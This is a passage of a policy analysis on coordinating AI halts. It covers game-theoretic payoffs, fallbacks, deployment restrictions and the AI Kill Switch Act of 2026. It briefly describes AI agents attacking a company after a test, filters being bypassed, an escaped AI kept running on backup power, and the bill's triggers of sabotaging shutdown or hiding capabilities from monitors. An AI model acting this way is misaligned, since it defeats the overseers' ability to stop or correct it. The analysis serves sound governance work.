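Experiments broadly agree with the theory. Barrett discusses one in which players in groups of six each received €40 and could contribute to a common fund over ten rounds. If the fund fell short of €120, each player had a 90 percent chance of losing their remaining money. If everyone had contributed €2 a round, each would have kept €20 for certain, yet only five of the ten groups reached the target. Barrett attributes the failures mainly to a rule against communicating. *Climate negotiations under scientific uncertainty* reports that fear of crossing a known threshold made collective action almost certain, while uncertainty about where the threshold lay turned the game back into a prisoner's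 dilemma.

For AI, there is no agreement even on what the threshold should measure. Sienicki and Sienicki note that there is no agreed measure of AI systems' capabilities or of people's capacity to control them. Barnett warns that governments may recognise a point of no return only after passing it. Anthropic sets thresholds for its own models, but it changed the one for automated AI research between its February and August reports. METR could not say for certain whether the July models had crossed that threshold.

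Barrett's result applies most directly to a pause, which has to set a limit, such as a cap on the computing used for training. If the danger could begin anywhere within a wide range, a developer that trains a slightly larger model gains an advantage while adding only slightly to the risk. Its rivals have the same incentive. Switching a system back on is a larger step because it brings back all of that system's risk at once. But a halt with exemptions would have the same weakness as a pause, since each extra office or air base that kept the system might add only a little danger.

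An AI agreement might need only the United States and China at first, which would give its negotiators an advantage over climate negotiators. In Barrett's model with a known threshold, a treaty among three or fewer countries can hold even in a prisoner's dilemma, because if one leaves, the others reduce their own efforts enough to make it worse off than if it had stayed. That threat would be less effective for AI if the parties could not tell who was still running a banned model.

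Governments could also agree on a limit without knowing where the danger begins, as climate negotiators did when they chose 2°C of warming. Such a limit makes cheating easier to define, but it doesn't deter cheating by itself, because going slightly over it is only slightly more dangerous. A penalty can provide that deterrent. Barrett, for example, credits the Montreal Protocol's trade restrictions with helping to turn ozone protection from a prisoner's dilemma into a coordination game.

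Better warning of the threshold would help too. Some natural systems recover more slowly from disturbances as they approach a tipping point, and scientists can look for this slowing. Barrett cautions that the method can miss real thresholds and signal false ones, and that stopping may be very expensive by the time it detects one. Warnings from incidents involving deployed AI may also come when stopping is very expensive, because the systems that produce the most evidence are often those people already depend on most.

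## Whether fallbacks and shutdown rules can keep halting affordable

A hospital loses less when an AI system stops if its radiologists have kept up their skills or an older model is ready to take over. Dependence is therefore partly a choice, and operators and governments may be able to limit the switching-off loss, L, while still using AI widely. Sienicki and Sienicki likewise distinguish delegation from loss of control. People can hand work to AI and still keep the right to decide, a workable replacement and institutions that can change the arrangement.

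Other industries plan for sudden stops. *AI Kill Switches* (Feldgoise, Chavez and Ji, 2026) describes safety systems at refineries and chemical plants that halt a process when they detect hazardous conditions. Plant owners know this will happen from time to time and can prepare for it. *Preparing for an AI ‘kill switch’* (McEachran, 2026) recommends that organisations using AI also plan for sudden stops.

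### Restrictions short of a shutdown

A developer that finds a danger in a released model has options between doing nothing and switching it off. *Deployment corrections* (O'Brien, Ee and Williams, 2023) listed them when few organisations had built much around language models. The list applies only to models whose copies the developer still controls.

| Type of restriction | Examples | Who loses service |
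|---|---|---|
| Users | Block suspected users, or admit only approved ones | The excluded users |
| Frequency of use | Cap the number of prompts per hour | Heavy users |
| Capabilities | Filter dangerous outputs, or limit how far the model acts on its own | Users who need those functions |
| Uses | Ban high-stakes applications, or cut the model off from the web and other tools | Users in those fields |
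| Shutdown | Withdraw the model, cut its power or destroy it | Everyone |

In one of the paper's imagined cases, a company raises its hourly limit on prompts, and political groups use the AI agents this makes possible to destabilise a small country's government. The company then restores the old limit for everyone except approved safety-critical customers, such as emergency services and energy firms.

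Exemptions like these can make a joint halt stable. Suppose two governments with an L of 10 exempt their emergency services and power companies, which reduces L to 5. With the other numbers from the worked example, the joint halt is stable if the exempt users account for less than a fifth of the danger. If they account for more, the governments are still in a prisoner's dilemma. The users with the best claim to an exemption may also account for the most danger, because a model that runs part of the power grid can do more damage than one that answers letters.

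Exemptions can also be unsafe because attackers could break into the exempt customers' accounts. In a second imagined case, attackers get past a model's filters faster than the company can repair them. The company considers keeping its approved customers connected, but withdraws the model completely because of this risk.

Developers have to build the tools to restrict a model before they need them. In June 2026, for example, Anthropic suspended Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for all users because it "had no reliable way to verify nationality in real-time", according to Roll Call's *AI companies would need ‘kill switch’ under new bipartisan bill* (2026).

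O'Brien and colleagues warned that a full shutdown could break customers' applications and, in some industries, cause deaths or serious economic harm. They expected the problem to grow as more people used AI for more sensitive work. Their examples of easy withdrawals were Microsoft's chatbot Tay, which lasted 16 hours, and Meta's Galactica model, which lasted three days, so nobody had time to depend on either. The Pentagon, by contrast, needed about 28 weeks to move most of its classified work off Claude.

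To limit the harm, O'Brien and colleagues advised developers to arrange fallbacks with customers in advance and to reserve the right in contracts to restrict a model. Developers already promise some continuity when they retire a model routinely. In 2025, for example, Anthropic promised customers at least 60 days' notice in its developer documentation, and it committed to keeping the weights of its publicly released models for as long as the company exists. But an emergency would leave no time for notice, and a stored model is a usable fallback only if someone has spare chips to run it on. Developers' best-known safety promises, such as OpenAI's commitment to pause development at a critical level of risk, do not provide customers with a substitute either.

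### How a fallback changes the game

In the worked example, two parties that each have an L of 10 are in a prisoner's dilemma. Suppose a fallback reduces a party's L to 5. The table does not yet include the price of the fallback.

| Who has a fallback | Payoffs if both halt | Payoffs if both run | Stable outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | −10, −10 | −15, −15 | Both run |
| Only the first party | −5, −10 | −15, −15 | Both run |
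| Both | −5, −5 | −15, −15 | Both halt, or both run |

If both parties have fallbacks, they are in an assurance game, in which each prefers to halt its system as long as the other does too. If only one has a fallback, its more dependent rival keeps its system running, so the prepared party does the same and gains nothing from having prepared.

A much better fallback would let a party halt alone, but most of the benefit would go to its rival. If one party reduced its L to 1 and halted while its rival ran, it would gain only 1 compared with both running, while its rival would gain 8. The party that halted would therefore have little reason to pay for the fallback.

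Some fallbacks work only when a single system stops. If an older model replaces the one switched off, users lose only the difference in usefulness between the two. This doesn't work if the older model has the same flaw, so O'Brien and colleagues suggest withdrawing earlier versions as well when it is unclear whether going back to one would solve the problem.

A second supplier doesn't help when all comparable systems must stop. Suppose it reduces L from 10 to 5 if one party halts alone, but leaves L at 10 if both halt. The payoff for halting alone rises from −23 to −18, which is still worse than the −15 for running. The payoff for a joint halt stays at −10, so the parties are still in a prisoner's dilemma.

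Trained staff are useful no matter how many systems stop, but they are hard to keep in practice while the AI does most of the work. Regular days without AI may not be enough. In the Polish colonoscopy study, endoscopists found fewer growths on such days than they had before AI was introduced. An employer might have to keep some people working without AI all the time, and would lose its benefits in their part of the work.

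Rehearsing a shutdown shows an organisation where it uses a system and which tasks fail without it. The Pentagon's contractors had to find this out after they were ordered to remove Claude. A rehearsal that rivals can watch may also build trust. Two parties with an L of 5 each need to be 60 percent sure that the other will halt before halting themselves, and seeing a rival manage a week without AI gives a government better grounds for that confidence than a promise does.

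In a staged withdrawal, the users who can switch most easily stop using the AI system first, while the others train staff or rebuild software. This works better for a danger that is growing slowly than for one that could cause harm soon.

Compensation can weaken opposition to a halt, but users have less reason to prepare for a halt if they expect full compensation. A government could reduce this problem by paying only users who had kept a fallback.

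### The AI Kill Switch Act

The U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) would make some of this preparation compulsory. Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced the bill on 23 July 2026, two days after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face break-in. It would apply to a company that offers an AI system to others if the computing used to develop the system cost more than $100 million at market prices and the company earned at least $500 million from the system in the previous calendar year.

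Such a company would have to be able to stop inference, cut off users, suspend particular accounts and shut the system down. It would also have to report serious incidents within 15 days. The Secretary of Homeland Security could order any of these actions after consulting the Secretary of Commerce and the Director of National Intelligence. The Secretary would first have to determine that one of the following had happened outside structured testing:

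- The system sabotaged or interfered with a lawful instruction to shut it down.
- It did something its developer or operator did not intend, causing at least 10 deaths or $100 million of damage.
- It concealed a capability, intention or action from a monitoring or shutdown mechanism.
- It pursued a goal that its developer or operator did not intend, which the bill calls a loss-of-control scenario.

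The company would have to warn users of the order as far as practicable and preserve the model's weights so that the halt could be reversed. A company that defied an order could face penalties of up to $20 million a day.

Read literally, the revenue test exempts a new model during its first months, when switching it off would do the least harm, and applies once many customers are paying for it. The Office of Rep. Ted Lieu's *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (2026) presents the bill as a response to the suspension of Fable 5 and Mythos 5, among other events. But those models were days old when Anthropic switched them off, so they had earned nothing the year before. Officials could close this gap, because the bill requires them to update its definitions every year.

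To account for disruption, the bill requires officials writing the rules to consider the risk to critical infrastructure and whether to make companies able to move dependent work to a backup system or an earlier version of the model. They could decide not to require this. When the Secretary orders a shutdown, the action only has to be "proportionate to the nature and immediacy of such incident", and the clause does not require the Secretary to weigh what users would lose.

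California's SB 1047, which Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in September 2024, would have required developers to be able to shut a model down fully and to consider, as appropriate, the risk that a shutdown could disrupt critical infrastructure. A full shutdown included stopping the model's training, so this duty would have covered both a halt and a pause. The AI Kill Switch Act names inference and user access but not training.

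A developer knows its customers better than a government department does, but it also has a reason to exaggerate the disruption that halting its model would cause. If disruption counts as a reason not to halt, a company can protect its model by making more customers depend on it. Requiring backups in response to that disruption, as the newer bill allows, would instead reduce dependence.

In late November the bill was still with the House Homeland Security Committee. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) reports that Lieu wanted it passed before the current Congress ends. If that fails, he will be in a better position to try again from January, when he takes the fourth-highest post among House Democrats. Two other bills from September 2026 have similar aims. The Stop Rogue AI Act would have a federal agency write standards for controlling AI agents, and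 the AI Emergency Button Act is a Republican proposal for a kill switch. Since August 2026, the European Commission has had the power to ask a developer to restrict or withdraw a general-purpose AI model.

### Who decides, and on what evidence

In *Who, If Anyone, Should Have a License to Kill AI?*, Frazier and Klaassen (2026) object that kill switch proposals leave it dangerously unclear who would use the switches, what they would shut off and when that would be justified. The AI Kill Switch Act answers some of these questions, but not all of them well.

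The bill gives the decision to the Secretary, who might use the power against a company the government dislikes. This is a realistic worry, since a federal judge found in August 2026 that the administration had unlawfully punished Anthropic for criticising it. A company could ask the Secretary within 48 hours to reconsider, but the order would stay in force meanwhile, and the request would fail if the Secretary didn't reply within five days. The company could also go to a federal appeals court, though the bill sets no deadline for the court to rule.

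One reply is that the government already has a cruder form of this power. *America's AI Kill Switch Has No Rules* (Small Wars Journal, 2026) summarises the legal scholar Alan Rozenshtein's argument that the suspension of Anthropic's models under export control law showed the United States has enormous power over frontier AI but no coherent standard for using it. A law with a written test, a report to Congress and a route to court would improve on that, even if the review should be faster.

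It is less clear what an order would shut off. The bill covers companies that build a model into their own products, but in TechTarget's *AI Kill Switch Act raises questions for CIOs*, the lawyer Nikki Bhargava expects it to affect mainly the developers and the first companies to build on their models. Most organisations that only use AI would have no duties under the bill, although they are the ones that need trained staff and a plan. The bill also has no exemption for military systems. Anthropic cannot shut down the models the Pentagon has already deployed, so it is hard to see how the company could comply with an order to do so.

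The criterion for when to act is both too broad and too narrow. AI agents quite often pursue goals that nobody intended, so a Secretary looking for a loss-of-control scenario could probably find one at any large developer. Yet results from a structured test would not count, however alarming. Even the Hugging Face break-in might not have qualified, because it began inside such a test and involved an unreleased model, as Broadband Breakfast notes. The agents did, however, go on to attack a company outside the test.

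A shutdown order also has to be one that authorities can carry out. Colgan, Bradley and colleagues (2026), in *Pulling the Plug on Rogue AI*, conclude that US authorities could not lawfully cut the power to an escaped AI system fast enough. The authorities might not know where it was running, and in two recent events data centres kept running on their own backup power after losing the grid. Colgan and colleagues criticise current proposals for focusing on who should decide to stop a system and neglecting how to stop it. In the worked model, this means that q, the share of the danger that halting removes, may be low, and no fallback can make up for a low q.

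The Washington Examiner's *An ‘AI kill switch’ won’t stop doomsday. It will cause it* (2026) goes further, as its title shows. A switch could do harm if criminals or a hostile state gained control of it, and more harm if hospitals and power companies had no fallback. So preparing users for a halt would also protect them from a malicious one.

### The dilemma over paying for fallbacks

A fallback costs money every day, even if a halt never comes. Bhargava calls shutdown functions costly and burdensome to build, and spare models and trained staff would add to the expense. A company that pays for fallbacks has to recover the money from its customers or owners, and O'Brien and colleagues feared that cautious companies would fall behind less cautious ones.

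Choosing whether to keep a fallback can then become another prisoner's dilemma. Suppose there is a 10 percent chance each year that two competitors learn their systems are dangerous. If both have fallbacks, they halt together and each loses 5. If either lacks one, both keep running and each expects to lose 15. A fallback costs 0.6 a year, and a competitor without one can undercut a rival that has one, taking 0.6 a year of its business.

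| A party's expected payoff per year | Rival has a fallback | Rival has none |
|---|---|---|
| Keep a fallback | −1.1 | −2.7 |
| Do without | −0.9 | −1.5 |

Each party does better without a fallback whatever the other does, so both end up with −1.5 when they could have had −1.1 by both keeping one. The result depends on how likely they think an emergency is. If they put the chance above 12 percent a year, they would be in an assurance game and would keep their fallbacks if they trusted each other to do the same. Below 6 percent, they would be in deadlock, because neither would think fallbacks worth keeping. Years without an accident could lower their estimates and lead companies to give up their fallbacks even if the danger had not changed.

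Mark Beall of the AI Policy Network, which supports the Lieu bill, thinks competition works the other way. "Brakes are the reason cars go fast," he said, arguing that developers who can shut down their agents will win customers their competitors can't. In the example, each party would keep a fallback whatever its rival did if having one brought in more than 0.6 a year of extra business.

Some evidence supports Beall's view. Bhargava says companies are already asking AI suppliers for something like a kill switch in their contracts. But those customers want to be able to stop an agent that misbehaves inside their own systems, which is worth paying for even if no general halt ever happens. That aim gives them no reason to pay for staff who could take over if every comparable model stopped, and a switch alone does not reduce L.

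Lieu's office cites a poll in which 86 percent of voters favoured requiring developers to be able to shut down powerful AI systems. People give up nothing by supporting such a rule, but they may feel differently when a service they use stops working.

A law requiring every developer to keep a fallback could solve the problem among competitors in one country, because none could undercut the others by doing without one. Hospitals and power companies that use AI need different preparations, which their own regulators could require. These rules would raise prices slightly for everyone, but in the example each competitor would be better off by 0.4 a year.

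National laws do not bind foreign rivals, however. *You're still going to be steamrolled by the super intelligences* (Hale, 2026) reports that the British government rejected calls for an AI kill switch in September 2026. Its title comes from the argument that American superintelligences would overwhelm Britain anyway. This is a good argument against relying on a halt by Britain alone, but a weaker one against keeping the ability to halt, which Britain would need if it joined an agreement with other countries.

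Governments that cannot yet agree on a halt might still agree to keep fallbacks, since they would give up far less by doing so. They could check each other's compliance by watching hospitals and tax offices rehearse a shutdown, which would reveal nothing about the models' weights. Armed forces would be harder to include, because a public rehearsal would show an enemy how well they fight without AI.
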